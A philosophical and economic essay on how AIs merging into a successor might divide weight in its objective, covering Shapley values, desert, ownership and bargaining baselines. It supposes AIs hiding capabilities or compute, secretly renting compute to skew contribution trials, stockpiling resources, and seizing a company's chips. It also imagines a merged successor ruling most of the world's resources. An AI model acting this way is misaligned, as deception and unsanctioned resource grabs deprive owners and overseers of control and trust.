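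Filter and colleagues also measure contribution as the ratio by which a party improves a coalition, instead of the amount. They argue that raising a weak model from 10% to 20% accuracy should count for more than raising a strong one from 90% to 92%. The ordinary Shapley value already counts it for more, since 10 points is more than 2, although they claim it does the opposite. The two measures can still differ a lot. When worth grows with the square of compute, the ratio measure, rescaled to add up to 100, gives A, B and C 64.7, 24.6 and 10.7, close to what the proportional Shapley value gives. The ratio measure fails in the projects with a minimum, because every party's contribution is zero. A coalition in these projects either starts from zero, where Filter and colleagues set the ratio contribution to zero, or has already succeeded and can't be improved.

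Hu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Black-Box Model Sharing with Fair Rewards and Payoffs*, consider parties who keep their models private and share only predictions, which a host combines into a weighted average. They define a coalition's worth as the total weight of its members' models in that average. Because this worth is additive, each party's Shapley value equals its average weight and takes almost no computation. This is the closest parallel to weights in a merged objective, and it shows how easily the reasoning becomes circular. The method for combining the predictions already sets how much each model counts, and the Shapley value only restates those weights. Hu and colleagues support their measure with a limit on the combined model's error, but that limit holds whichever weights the host chooses, so it doesn't show that a model with a large weight contributed more.

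### Hiding and exaggerating

Compute is relatively easy to check. Chips take up space and use power, so an inspector could count most of them. Capability is harder to check because the party being tested takes part in the test.

Yokoo and colleagues assume that parties can hide skills but can't claim skills they lack, because the others would discover the lie when they asked for the skill. That is reasonable for a group that keeps working together, but in a merger the others may discover a false claim only after the successor exists and the objective weights are fixed.

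Test runs can also give false results. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on companies that train a model together without showing one another their data. After training the joint model, the companies retrain it on various subsets of their data only to calculate each one's contribution, so the attack doesn't change the joint model's quality. The attacker uses better data than it has in runs where a good result raises its Shapley value, and worse data in runs where a good result lowers it. In experiments, this raised an attacker's Shapley value by up to 210% and its last-in contribution by up to four orders of magnitude.

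Three AIs could do the same. Suppose they hold trials to decide their shares of the 90-unit project. A and B have 80 units between them, but they secretly rent another 10 for their joint trial, and it succeeds. C now seems to add nothing when it arrives last, and it never adds anything when it arrives earlier. The Shapley values become 50, 50 and 0, although the real project can't run without C.

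Zheng and colleagues propose an alternative, Truth-Shapley, and prove that it is the only measure that satisfies a set of key axioms and makes honest reporting each client's best strategy. It protects against lies about data in the retraining runs, but it would have to be extended to handle an AI that hides its capabilities.

A party can sometimes hide resources without reducing its share. In the 90-unit project, A needs to declare only 40 of its 50 units. The three AIs then have exactly 90 units between them, so A is still essential. It still gets 33.3 and keeps 10 units outside the merger. Under a rule based on compute, declaring 40 units would cut its share from 50 to 44.4. So in this case the Shapley value gives A less reason to be open about its resources, and an AI that held some back might have motives beyond keeping the compute.

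### Stockpiling before the merger

A contribution rule should reward parties for bringing more, and Filter and colleagues make this one of their fairness conditions. If a party's data improves at least one coalition more than before and everything else stays the same, its reward must rise, unless it already has the best model available. This encourages parties to share data they already have, but also to acquire more before contributions are measured, whether or not the project needs it.

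The next table shows what happens in the 90-unit project if A buys compute before the merger while B and C stay at 30 and 20. The project is worth 100 in every row.

| A's compute | A's Shapley value | A's share by compute |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| 60 | 50.0 | 54.5 |
| 70 | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| 90 | 100.0 | 64.3 |

With 60 units, A can run the project with B alone, so C's Shapley share drops to zero. With 70, A can choose between B and C, and with 90 it needs neither. The first 10 extra units add 16.7 percentage points to A's share under the Shapley value and 4.5 under the compute rule. The Shapley value rises in jumps, so one more unit can raise A's share a lot or not at all, while under the compute rule every extra unit raises it.

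When one AI buys compute, another that bought nothing can also gain. In the 60-unit project, if B buys 10 units it has 40, and B and C can now complete the project without A. Any two AIs are enough, so each gets 33.3, which doubles both B's share and C's. B and C might each wait for the other to buy the extra compute.

A rule based on compute gives everyone a reason to buy compute, and the total cost can be large. Suppose three AIs start with no compute, can buy it at a price of 1 per unit, and will divide a gain of 100 in proportion to what they hold. The project needs only 30 units in total. If each AI buys the amount that is best for it given what the others buy, each buys 22.2 units. Together they spend 66.7, and each keeps 11.1 after paying for its compute. If they had agreed on equal shares first and bought 10 units each, each would have kept 23.3.

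The extra compute may not all be wasted, because the successor could use it, unlike weapons that AIs might build to improve their bargaining position. If output grows with compute, part of the spending pays for itself. The parties could also base shares on what each held at an earlier date, so that later purchases wouldn't count. But an AI that expected such a rule would start buying sooner, and the rule would favor whichever AI had begun to accumulate compute before the others thought of merging.

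## Whether supplying more means deserving more

Suppose the AIs have settled all this. They agree on who the parties are, nobody has hidden or exaggerated anything, and they have a contribution figure for each party. A still has to explain why a bigger figure should earn a bigger weight. It could point to its bargaining power, but that only explains what A can get. To show that it ought to get more, A needs an argument about desert, meaning what others owe a party because of something it has done or is. The argument has three premises:

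1. Parties to a joint project deserve to share what it yields in proportion to what they contributed.
2. The chosen measure, such as the Shapley value, captures what each party contributed.
3. The return they deserve is weight in the merged objective.

Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the others. A surgeon's patients may think she deserves a lot for her work without thinking that her fee measures what she deserves or that she should have extra votes.

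### Desert in proportion to contribution

Aristotle, in *The Nicomachean Ethics*, held that a just distribution is proportional. In the chapter *Of that which is just in correction* he applied this to partners with a common fund, whose shares should be in the same ratio as the sums they put in. Coins are interchangeable, so the partners don't need to ask whose coins earned the profit. Aristotle also noticed that a proportion needs a standard, because everyone agrees that shares should follow merit, but democrats, oligarchs and aristocrats mean different things by it.

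A worker's marginal product is the amount by which output would fall if that worker left. In *The Distribution of Wealth*, first published in 1899, the American economist John Bates Clark (1908) argued that perfectly free competition would pay each worker and owner of capital their marginal product, and he described this payment as "the amount of wealth which that agent creates". He was answering the charge that employers exploit workers. His answer depends on both a prediction about wages and a claim about who creates what, and the prediction could be right even if the claim is wrong.

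The economist Frank Knight accepted much of this economics in "The Ethics of Competition" (1923) but not the moral conclusion. Markets measure a product by its price, which depends on what people with money want, so someone who makes worthless things for rich buyers can have a large marginal product. A merger has a similar problem, because the parties measure contributions by how well they serve the parties' own goals. An AI that is excellent at making paperclips can be credited with a large contribution even if paperclips aren't worth making.

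John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a person's marginal product depends on how many other people offer the same skills, but their moral worth does not. He still thought that if a fair institution promises to pay people for doing something and they do it, they are entitled to the pay, which he called a legitimate expectation. That entitlement depends on a rule already being in place, so AIs that have not yet merged can't use it as a reason for choosing a contribution rule. Once they had adopted one, an AI could complain if the others broke it.

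The political philosopher David Miller defended desert by contribution in *Principles of Social Justice* (1999). Evan Behrle's *Desert and Economic Interdependence* sets out the reasoning that Miller and others use. An economy exists to benefit the people in it, so workers contribute the benefit their work brings to others, and market value roughly measures that benefit. This gives a partial reply to Rawls. The tenth doctor in a village adds less to the villagers' health than the first, however good a doctor she is. Miller also denied that luck always cancels desert, because nobody would deserve anything if people had to deserve everything that made them deserving. A bad archer who hits the bullseye by a fluke doesn't deserve the prize, but an archer born with good eyesight can deserve it.

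Thomas Mulligan (2018), in *Justice and the Meritocratic State*, argues that people deserve income only for contributions that come from merit, such as skill and effort. The singer Katy Perry earns vastly more than slightly less talented singers because fans don't regard them as substitutes for her. Mulligan calls the excess an economic rent and says that nobody can deserve it, since it depends on the absence of competitors and not on her.

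This fits badly with the Shapley value, which Mulligan recommends for measuring contributions. In his example, a capitalist owns some tools. One worker can make $10 with them, two workers can make $17, and neither tools nor workers can make anything alone. The Shapley values are $9 for the capitalist and $4 for each worker, and Mulligan concludes that this is what they deserve. If a second capitalist joins with identical tools that nobody needs, output stays at $17, but the first capitalist's Shapley value falls to about $3.08, each worker's rises to about $5.42, and the second capitalist also gets about $3.08. Nearly $6 of the original $9 therefore came from having no competitor, which is what Mulligan means by a rent.

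An AI's Shapley value also depends on which other AIs exist. In the project that needs 60 units of compute, B's is 16.7, but it would be 50 if C didn't exist. Jeppe von Platz poses a general dilemma of this kind in *The Principle of Merit and the capital-labour split* (2021), arguing that the kind of contribution idealized markets reward is not a plausible standard of merit, and that capitalist economies tend not to reward the kind that could be one.

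Some people would prefer to reward effort. *Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) describes an altruistic project that needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work. Peter Parasite telephones Anna Altruist about it, and she provides all the money and work. In another version, Pamela Philanthropist makes the same call and then provides half the money and half the work. If the caller and Anna are both essential, the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit in both versions. Subtracting everyone's costs from their shares would leave Peter with more than Anna, but it would not reduce his credit.

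Sempere also mentions the apple that supposedly led Newton to the law of gravity. The apple made a difference, but nobody thinks it deserved anything. So contributing is not enough to deserve a return, and the contributor must also be capable of deserving one. It is unclear whether an AI is. Even if it is, an AI that only held compute until the merger would have a weak case. The premise that contributors deserve a proportional return is most convincing when someone chose to do something that helped the others and gave something up to do it.

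### Marginal products and what each party produced

The economist Amartya Sen questioned whether a marginal product is something a person has produced. Equitable Growth's *Morning Must Read* (2014) reprints the main passage of his 1982 essay "Just Deserts", a review of a book by fellow economist P. T. Bauer. Sen granted that marginal products are useful for deciding where to put additional resources, but they don't show how much each resource produced when several produce something together. Bauer replied in The New York Review of Books that people normally earn their incomes rather than extract them from others. Sen answered that "earned" has moral force only if recipients produced their incomes, and that Bauer had still not defended the claim that they do.

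Behrle thinks Sen's point is correct but less damaging than it seems. A worker whose marginal product is one chair need not have built any particular chair, but the difference of one chair may still measure how important the worker was as a cause of the total output. On this view, a contribution rule can stop trying to identify each party's own piece of the product and reward causal importance instead. However, marginal products also have trouble measuring causal importance.

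One difficulty is that they may not add up to the output. Philip Wicksteed, another economist, worked out in 1894 when they do. The main condition is constant returns to scale, which means that multiplying every input by *t* multiplies output by *t*. If a project produces *F* from *K* units of chips and *L* units of electricity, then

*F*(*tK*, *tL*) = *t* × *F*(*K*, *L*)

Differentiating both sides with respect to *t* and then setting *t* to 1 gives

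*K* × (marginal product of chips) + *L* × (marginal product of electricity) = *F*

If output is *K* to the power 0.7 times *L* to the power 0.3, where *K* is units of chips and *L* is units of electricity, then 100 units of each produce an output of 100. One more unit of chips adds about 0.7, and one more unit of electricity adds about 0.3. Paying for every unit at these rates gives the owners of chips 70 and the owners of electricity 30, which uses up the whole output. With increasing returns, such payments add up to more than the output, as the AIs' last-in contributions did when worth grew with the square of compute.

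The theorem also assumes that each payment is for a small unit. If A owns all the chips and B owns all the electricity, each has a last-in contribution of 100, because neither can produce anything without the other. This didn't matter much for Clark's workers, because there were many of them and each supplied only a little of the labor, but a merger might have only two or three parties.

Another difficulty is that several people can together cause an outcome that would still have happened if any one of them had not acted. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot him at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so neither shooter makes a difference to whether he dies. Parfit concluded that an act that does no harm by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

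Sempere calculates that the Shapley value assigns half a death to each of two shooters, but isn't sure that this is right. Many people would say that each is fully to blame. Behrle points out that blame does not have to be divided, so both can be fully responsible. Sempere also asks how the shooters should split a million-dollar bounty, which does have to be divided. Weights in a merged objective are like the bounty because only their ratios matter, so a larger weight for A means relatively less for B and C.

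Parfit gave a separate warning about dividing credit. Four people can save 100 trapped miners by standing on a platform, and five are available. One of the five could instead go elsewhere and save 10 other people alone. If he counts a quarter of the credit for the miners as his own, joining seems to save 25 lives, which is better than 10. But the others can manage without him, so 110 people live if he goes and only 100 if he stays. Sempere says that the Shapley value handles this case properly, and it does favor going, since his Shapley value is 28 if he goes and 26 if he stays. But that difference is small, given that his choice decides whether ten people live. His share of the credit is therefore not the same as his reason for acting. Sen made the converse point about marginal products.

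### The magic house

Behrle's main example combines shared production with effects that don't depend on any one individual. One hundred workers build a house of mud and thatch that multiplies whatever they put in it by 100. The house would have been built even if any one of them had stayed away. Ninety-nine of the workers then put in one bushel of wheat each and the last puts in ten, so they end up with 10,900 bushels.

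Removing any one of the 99 ordinary workers would reduce the harvest by 100 bushels, and removing the most productive worker would reduce it by 1,000. These marginal products add up to exactly the total output of 10,900 bushels, so Wicksteed's problem does not arise. Behrle still thinks it is wrong to pay the most productive worker ten times as much as each of the others, because all 100 contributed equally to building the house. Their marginal products include no credit for that work, since the house could have been built without any one of them. He relies on a principle that Mulligan also accepts, that people can deserve something only on the basis of facts about them, and the most productive worker's 1,000 bushels are partly a fact about the other 99 workers.

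If only builders who could have stopped the project received credit, no one would get any for the house. The Shapley value does better, because in some orders of arrival a worker completes a group large enough to build it. The result depends on how many workers the house needs, which Behrle leaves open. The table assumes that a group too small to build the house keeps its own wheat.

| Workers needed for the house | Marginal products: ordinary worker, last worker | Shapley values: ordinary worker, last worker |
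|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100, 1,000 | 100.8, 919.8 |
| 50 | 100, 1,000 | 104.4, 563.4 |
| 99 | 100, 1,000 | 108.8, 126.8 |

If the house needs 50 workers, the last worker gets about 5.4 times as much as the others. This is close to Behrle's estimate that a fair distribution would be about half as unequal as marginal products. If the house needs 99 workers, the shares are nearly equal.

Behrle nevertheless rejects the Shapley value for whole economies because it requires knowing, for example, how much an investment bank's analyst would contribute as the first person in the economy, or the thousandth. An economy of a thousand people has no investment banks, so that job wouldn't exist. This objection is weaker for AIs whose compute could run on its own, because one can at least ask what A would achieve without B and C. The objection applies in full to an AI that is useful only inside a large industry,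 such as one that designs parts for other firms' chip factories.

Mulligan suggests another fix for marginal products that don't add up to the total: paying people in proportion to them. Behrle answers with a variation on the house example. Each ordinary worker now adds 0.001% of the house's total effect, and the last worker adds 0.1%. Together these contributions come to less than 0.2% of the effect, yet dividing the product in proportion to them would give the last worker half of everything. Proportional scaling can turn tiny differences in contribution into enormous differences in pay. Three AIs that could almost do without one another would run the same risk if they rescaled their last-in contributions.

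### Whether Young's axioms answer Sen

H. Peyton Young's *Individual contribution and just compensation* (1988) is the most direct attempt to make payment by contribution a rule of justice. Young observed that people find rewarding contribution ethically appealing even when they have no theory of competitive markets in mind, and he asked what rewarding contribution would mean among people who cooperate. He proposed the Shapley value and defended it with the marginality principle behind his 1985 theorem, which holds that a factor's share should depend only on its own contribution to output.

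The result answers Sen's complaint that marginal-product accounting is consistent only under special assumptions, because Shapley values always add up to the total. It does not answer his complaint that a marginal product is not what someone produced, because the marginality principle assumes that a party's contribution is the set of differences it makes to various coalitions. Someone who agrees with Sen would reject that premise, so the theorem would not persuade them. Young could reply that people need a reasonable way to divide a joint product whether or not there is a fact about who made which part. That is a good defense of the Shapley value as a convention, but it does not support the claim that A deserves its share because A produced it.

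Even the marginality principle can lead to different divisions. For smooth production functions, Young used a similar principle to derive Aumann–Shapley pricing. This method scales the whole project up from nothing in fixed proportions, rather than adding the parties one at a time, and gives each input its average marginal product along the way. In the example with chips and electricity, chips get 70 and electricity gets 30. The ordinary Shapley value, which divides the total among owners rather than inputs, gives A and B 50 each if they are the only owners of the two inputs, since both are essential. An AI that owned the chips would therefore prefer Aumann–Shapley pricing, and an AI that owned the electricity would prefer the ordinary Shapley value.

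*Fair Compensation* (Stovall 2021) compares rules for a firm that assigns workers to tasks. Suppose the firm needs one worker to bake and one to sell. Ann would produce 10 at baking or 8 at selling, and Bob would produce 9 at baking or 2 at selling. The firm produces the most, 17, when Ann sells and Bob bakes.

| Rule | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| What each produced in the assigned task | 8 | 9 |
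| Shapley value | 9 | 8 |

Here we know exactly who made what, which is the information Sen thought was missing from most joint production. Bob produced more, but Ann has the higher Shapley value because she would have been the better baker working alone. If her baking improved to 11, the firm would still want her to sell and its output would stay at 17, but her Shapley value would rise to 9.5.

Stovall proves that each of these three rules is the only efficient and symmetric one with a certain property. The equal split never responds to "irrelevant" changes in a worker's productivity. Under payment by individual output, everyone else's pay stays the same if a worker leaves along with his task. Under the Shapley value, any two workers have the same effect on each other's pay, so Ann would gain 1 if Bob left and Bob would gain 1 if Ann left. All three properties sound fair, and choosing between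 them settles whether Ann or Bob deserves more. The parties can use the axioms to see what they are committed to, but they need other grounds for choosing a property in the first place.

### Reward and authority

Even if A contributed half of the joint product and deserves half of it, it doesn't follow that A deserves half of the weight. A weight of 0.5 can give A many different shares of the product, depending on the parties' utility functions. More importantly, a weight affects everything the successor does for as long as it exists.

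Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that if people had formed a city to make money, the oligarchs would have a strong argument, because a partner who put in one mina out of a hundred should not get as much as the partner who put in the rest. But he thought that a city exists so that its people can live well, and that those who contribute most to that purpose have a better claim to a share in the city, even if others are richer.

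Mulligan also treats the two questions separately. In his theory, people deserve income for what they have contributed and jobs for how well qualified they are. The largest contributor to a firm's past profits is not necessarily the best person to run it. David Ellerman goes further in *On the Labor Theory of Property*, arguing that economists who debate whether workers get their marginal products have skipped an earlier question: "Who is to be the firm in the first place?" His answer is the people who work in it, who should together own what it produces and bear its debts. On that view, a party that only supplied compute could claim payment but not a say in how the successor uses it.

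An AI could object that influence over the successor is the only reward it can use. A paperclip maximizer, for example, values money only as a way of getting paperclips. But the successor could promise it a fixed number of paperclips, as many as its contribution justified, instead of a permanent place in the objective. After making them, the successor would have no further obligation to make paperclips, whatever new resources it found.

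If the successor gains far more resources than the parties brought, it matters a lot whether contribution also determines how the gains are divided. Suppose A, B and C bring resources worth 50, 30 and 20, and their successor later controls 10,000. With logarithmic utilities and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the successor spends 5,000 on A's goals, 3,000 on B's and 2,000 on C's. If contribution determined only how the original 100 was divided, and the parties shared the remaining 9,900 equally, they would get 3,350, 3,330 and 3,320. A's lead over C would shrink from 3,000 to 30.

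A would reply that none of the 10,000 would exist without the original 100, and that investors who provide half of a company's capital keep half of its profits however large it becomes. Investors have that claim because the founders agreed to those terms, which makes it a legitimate expectation in Rawls's sense. The agreement doesn't show that half was the right share. The parties to the merger could have good practical reasons for permanent weights, such as getting A to join at all, but these reasons of bargaining or incentive wouldn't show that A had earned its weight.

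Miller's theory limits the role of contribution in another way, by applying different principles of justice to different relationships. People who cooperate only to pursue their own ends should divide things by desert, families and close communities should divide them by need, and people in their role as citizens should divide them equally. AIs negotiating a merger resemble the first group. But if their successor came to control most of the world's resources, everyone living under it, including people and animals who had no part in the negotiation, would be more like citizens.

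### Beings who supply nothing

The null player axiom gives nothing to a party that adds nothing. Mulligan lists it among conditions he calls "simple, uncontroversial, and alluring". It sounds right for splitting a firm's earnings, but most of de Clippel and Rozen's judges did not follow it.

The axiom is harder to accept as a rule for weights. Infants, people who are too ill to work and most wild animals would add nothing to a merger of superintelligent AIs, and the same might be true of other humans if machines could do everything they do. Few people think that a baby's claim to food depends on its productivity. The claim has other grounds, such as need or the capacity to suffer. In an ordinary economy, someone who contributes nothing to a firm gets no share of its income but can still live on support from family, charity or the state. Those sources of support would be gone if the successor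 owned everything.

One reply in forum discussions of mergers is that the merging parties may already care about beings that supply nothing. Let D be an animal that supplies nothing and gets no weight of its own. Suppose party A's utility is 90% its own project and 10% D's welfare, measured on comparable scales. If A's weight in the merged objective is 0.5, D's welfare counts for 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving D a separate weight would count its welfare twice, once for its own sake and once because A cares about it. This argument is reasonable for a merger that includes AIs built to care about humans and animals.

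D's protection would then depend on how productive the parties that care about it are. In the project that needs 60 units, with logarithmic utilities, A's weight is 0.667 and C's is 0.167. D's welfare would count for 0.067 if A were the one that cared about it and for 0.017 if C were, though D could suffer just as much in either case. If all the goals were linear and competed for the same resources, D would get nothing either way, because A's own project would count for more. If no party cared about D, D would have no protection under this reply. The reply assumes that someone with weight already has the right values, so it can't show that giving D no weight is fair.

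Whether D counts as a null player also depends on how worth is measured. If worth means total weighted utility, as in Shapley's method for parties that can't pay one another, D may add to it just by benefiting from a share, like the trader in Shafer's market who owned nothing. But D would first have to be on the list of parties, and the AIs would have no selfish reason to put it there.

Parties that wanted to protect D could drop the axiom and keep efficiency, symmetry and additivity. They could then use the mixture of the Shapley value and an equal split that described the average judge. With contributions of 50, 30, 20 and 0, and 80% of the total divided by Shapley value, A, B, C and D would get 45, 29, 21 and 5. C would get slightly more than under the Shapley value alone, so the gains to C and D would come entirely from A and B. The equal split would also reward anyone who could add claimants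 to the list, and the AIs would need a way to decide which beings belong on it.

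## Whether the resources were the agent's own to contribute

Even if the argument from desert works and a party deserves weight in proportion to its contribution, A can claim credit for 50 units of compute only if the compute was A's to give. In a realistic case, a company bought the chips, engineers designed the training that gave A its abilities and goals, and A learned from text that millions of people wrote. If an employee contributed the employer's truck to a partnership, the partners would owe the employer for it.

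### Rawls on undeserved advantages

Rawls thought that people do not deserve the advantages behind their contributions, even when nobody disputes who owns what. In *Distributive Justice*, Rawls (1968) considered a free market in which anyone may compete for any job, and where what people own is the accumulated result of earlier holdings, talent, upbringing and luck. Good schools for everyone would weaken the influence of social class, but incomes would still depend on talent, which people get through what he called the natural lottery. Rawls did not think talented people deserve credit for developing their gifts either, because the character this takes, and even the willingness to make an effort, depend on fortunate family and social circumstances.

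Rawls's difference principle allows the better-off to have more if the arrangement also improves the prospects of the worst-off. Suppose A has 50 units to bring to a project with B and C, which would yield 80 if A brought 30 units and 100 if it brought all 50. With equal shares, A brings only 30 and each party gets 26.7. If A is promised 40, it brings all 50, and B and C get 30 each. The difference principle allows A's larger share because B and C gain from it, so A can't claim the 40 as something it deserves.

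Rawls meant the principle to apply to the basic institutions of a society, not to smaller associations. Like Miller's principle of equality among citizens, it would therefore matter most if the successor came to rule over everyone.

An AI's advantages look even less deserved than a person's. A may have more compute than C only because its company raised money a year earlier. If A works hard, that is because its developers trained it to. But the blog post *Rawls and Desert* objects that on Rawls's view nobody can deserve anything, since every achievement depends partly on something inborn. If the objection is right, Rawls's argument doesn't show that an AI deserves less than a person who contributed the same resources.

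### Nozick's reply

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick replied to Rawls that the foundations of desert need not themselves be deserved "all the way down". Miller later made a similar point about the archer born with good eyesight. But Nozick did not rest his own theory on desert. Babcock, a libertarian writer, traces Nozick's distinction between desert and entitlement to the philosopher Joel Feinberg. In Nozick's example, a restaurant with good food, fair prices and hardworking staff may deserve your custom but isn't entitled to it. A cruel grandchild can be entitled to a fortune under a will without deserving any of it.

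Nozick's argument runs as follows:

1. People are entitled to their natural assets, such as their talents.
2. If people are entitled to something, they are entitled to whatever flows from it through certain kinds of process.
3. People's holdings flow from their natural assets.

They are therefore entitled to their holdings, even if the distribution of talent is morally arbitrary.

If A borrows this argument, it no longer claims that it earned its compute, only that it obtained it properly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, that means through just first acquisition, just transfer, or the correction of an earlier injustice. Nozick called the principles for each a "complicated truth" and did not try to formulate them.

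With this reply, A also loses its case for proportional weights. Nozick stressed that people acquire what they are entitled to through wages, bets, gifts, investments and finds, so their holdings follow no single pattern. If A, B and C all own their compute, a merger on equal terms and a merger that gives A 90% of the weight would be equally just, as long as everyone agreed freely. Shapley weights would be one option they could agree on.

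The first premise is also harder to apply to an AI. A person's memory and eyesight are part of that person, and nobody else owned them first. Somebody manufactured A's chips and somebody bought them, so A would own them only if they had passed to it through a series of legitimate transfers. A's abilities also came from other people's work.

### The AI, its owner, its developer and the public

On Nozick's theory, the owner's claim is the simplest. If the company still owns the chips, A can bring them to a merger only as the company's agent, and any weight given for them should go to the company's goals. This hardly matters if A and the company have the same goals. But if A wants paperclips and the company wants to cure diseases, putting a weight of 0.5 on A's goals would reward the company's contribution with paperclips instead of cures. If the company had given A the chips outright, A would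 be like an heir, entitled to them without having done anything to deserve them.

The developer has a better claim under theories that reward skill and effort, since its engineers gave A the abilities that make the compute useful. But it may already have been paid for that work, and it would also have to accept responsibility for A's faults. If A's goals turned out to be dangerous, it would be odd to reward the developer for A's contribution and overlook the danger.

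The public's claim rests on the text A learned from. A's developer didn't pay most of the writers, so it can't say that they have already been compensated, as it could of a chip supplier. It could reply that people who learn from books don't owe the authors a share of their salaries, but that comparison is less convincing for a system that learned from a large part of everything people have written. Since no one writer made a noticeable difference, the claim makes most sense as a collective one, which the parties could meet by giving weight to the general welfare. Rawls's idea of treating the distribution of talent as common property, from which everyone should benefit, also lends support to this approach.

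A's claim is strongest for what it earned after training. Suppose the company gave it 10 units of compute, and A earned the other 40 by writing software for customers. The 40 units look much more like wages than an inheritance. The company might still claim them as the earnings of its property, and that claim would be hard to reject if A were just a tool.

The Shapley value can't rank these claims. If all four claimants were essential to A's participation in the 90-unit project and negotiated as a bloc, each would get a quarter of A's 33.3, regardless of who worked, paid or gave permission, because each could have blocked the project.

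### What an AI would need in order to deserve anything

A claim of desert involves a deserver, something deserved, and a feature of the deserver that justifies it, which Feinberg called the desert base. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives the example of a student who deserves a high grade for excellent work. Feinberg saw no conceptual barrier to deservers that are not persons. We can say that a beautiful ancient city deserves to be preserved, so being a machine doesn't by itself rule A out.

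Behrle and Mulligan accept that desert must rest on facts about the deserver. This condition excludes little here, since it is a fact about A that A holds 50 units. Some philosophers accept a stricter condition, that people must be responsible for what makes them deserving. This has counterexamples, since diners poisoned by a restaurant deserve compensation and a sick child deserves care, although none of them is responsible for what happened. But they deserve something because of what they suffered, while A wants a reward for what it supplied. For rewards of that kind, the responsibility condition still seems right.

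The argument that A can't meet it starts with where A's goals came from. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that most philosophers deny moral responsibility to AI agents because people outside the system define its goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called computers "intentional systems", meaning that it is useful to describe them as having purposes, but he did not think this was enough to make something a moral agent. On this view, an AI might have a status like that of an infant or a complex animal, which has aims but isn't responsible for its acts.

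*Beyond Personhood* (2024) separates causing something from being morally responsible for it. A language model might represent moral judgments in great detail and write that one action is better than another, but this doesn't give it control over which action anyone takes. The argument is strongest for a system that only produces text. An AI that could rent servers, negotiate a merger and hand over its hardware would be carrying out its decisions, but it would still be unclear whether it had the right kind of control over the goals behind them.

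*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) describes an argument by the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders that a system able to learn its own mode of operation from experience could be accountable for moral action. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) reports the bolder suggestion that, if limited memory and reasoning errors make people less responsible for their beliefs, an AI with fewer such limits might be more responsible for its beliefs than a human. For present systems, though, it holds that the designer or deployer will generally be responsible.

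Defenders of AI desert can also question why the origin of a goal matters. A daughter whose parents raised her to love the violin can still deserve applause for her playing. Her desert seems to depend on whether she can later think about what she values and change her mind. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* reports a similar standard, which would require an AI to deliberate about goals of its own and evaluate them.

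The AIs in most discussions of mergers would fail that test. A pure paperclip maximizer may rewrite its own code and agree to a combined objective, but it judges every change by how many paperclips will result and never asks whether paperclips are worth making. An AI that had less clearly defined goals and did ask whether they were worth pursuing would have a stronger claim to its weight. By this standard, the agents whose mergers are easiest to model with utility functions are the least likely to deserve their weight.

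Even a responsible AI may be unable to benefit from a reward. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal for identifying AI agents and making them liable, calls AIs goal-oriented because their complex behavior tends to bring about particular results. It does not assume that an AI feels satisfaction when it succeeds. Penalties could still influence such an agent, and weight in a merged objective could still persuade it to join, but it's unclear that either would be good or bad for the agent. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) describes a wider view, on which satisfying desires or having robust agency might matter morally even without conscious experience. On that view, an AI that got what it wanted might be better off.

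Even if A can't deserve anything, the people who supplied its compute may deserve a return. The weight would then go to their goals, which might be nothing like A's.

### Gauthier's starting position

The parties could leave desert aside and look at how each of them reached their starting position in the bargain. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier (1986) argued that rational bargaining must start from a position in which nobody has taken advantage of anybody else. He rejected the economist James Buchanan's view that it should start from whatever happens when people don't cooperate, which could include the results of raids, and Harsanyi's view that it should start from the parties' threats.

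Gauthier called his condition the proviso, after John Locke's requirement that people who take land leave enough, and as good, for others. It forbids bettering your own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's. According to Hubin and Lambeth's *Providing for Rights* (1988), you worsen my situation if I would have done better in your absence, and you better yours through me if you do better than you would have in my absence. You violate the proviso only if you do both. In Gauthier's example, someone fishing upstream dumps waste that kills fish downstream. This doesn't violate the proviso, because the upstream fisher would have dumped the waste anyway and gains nothing from having a neighbor.

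In the earlier two-party example, B's threat to destroy the 80 that A can make alone raises B's share of their joint 100 from 10 to 50. Alone, A would have 80 and B would have nothing. A 50-50 deal leaves A 30 worse off than that and B 50 better off, so B would be taking advantage of A. Bargaining therefore has to start from 80 for A and 0 for B, which leaves a gain of 20 to divide. Gauthier's rule asks each party to give up the same fraction of the most it could have claimed. Each could have claimed at most the whole 20, so each gives up half, and A gets 90 and B gets 10.

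The proviso also applies to an AI that seized its compute. In the project that needs 60 units, suppose A took 20 of its 50 units from a company that has no other compute. The table gives the Shapley values based on the holdings before and after the seizure.

| | A | B | C | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute after the seizure | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Compute before the seizure | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
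| Shapley value | 33.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

The seizure doubled A's share and halved B's, although nobody took anything from B. Starting from the holdings before the seizure includes the company in bargaining that A would otherwise conduct without it.

A might say that it has since become cooperative and should be judged on its present conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on Nozick discusses a similar case, in which people seize a state built on plunder and immediately start respecting everyone's rights. It seems right to judge that state mainly by how it now behaves. The same reasoning might justify letting A go on running the 20 units, if it ran them well, but it doesn't justify counting them as A's contribution.

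### Whether rivals could agree on a baseline

Hubin and Lambeth found several difficulties with measuring advantage by comparison with someone's absence, and AIs could exploit these difficulties. If a cruel slave owner's slaves would otherwise belong to an even crueler one, then by this measure the first owner does not worsen their situation, because they would be worse off without that owner. A could likewise say that B would have taken the company's chips if A had not.

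It's also unclear how long an absence to imagine. The company would still have its chips if A had been absent only on the day of the seizure, but if A had never existed, the company might never have bought them and would have the money instead.

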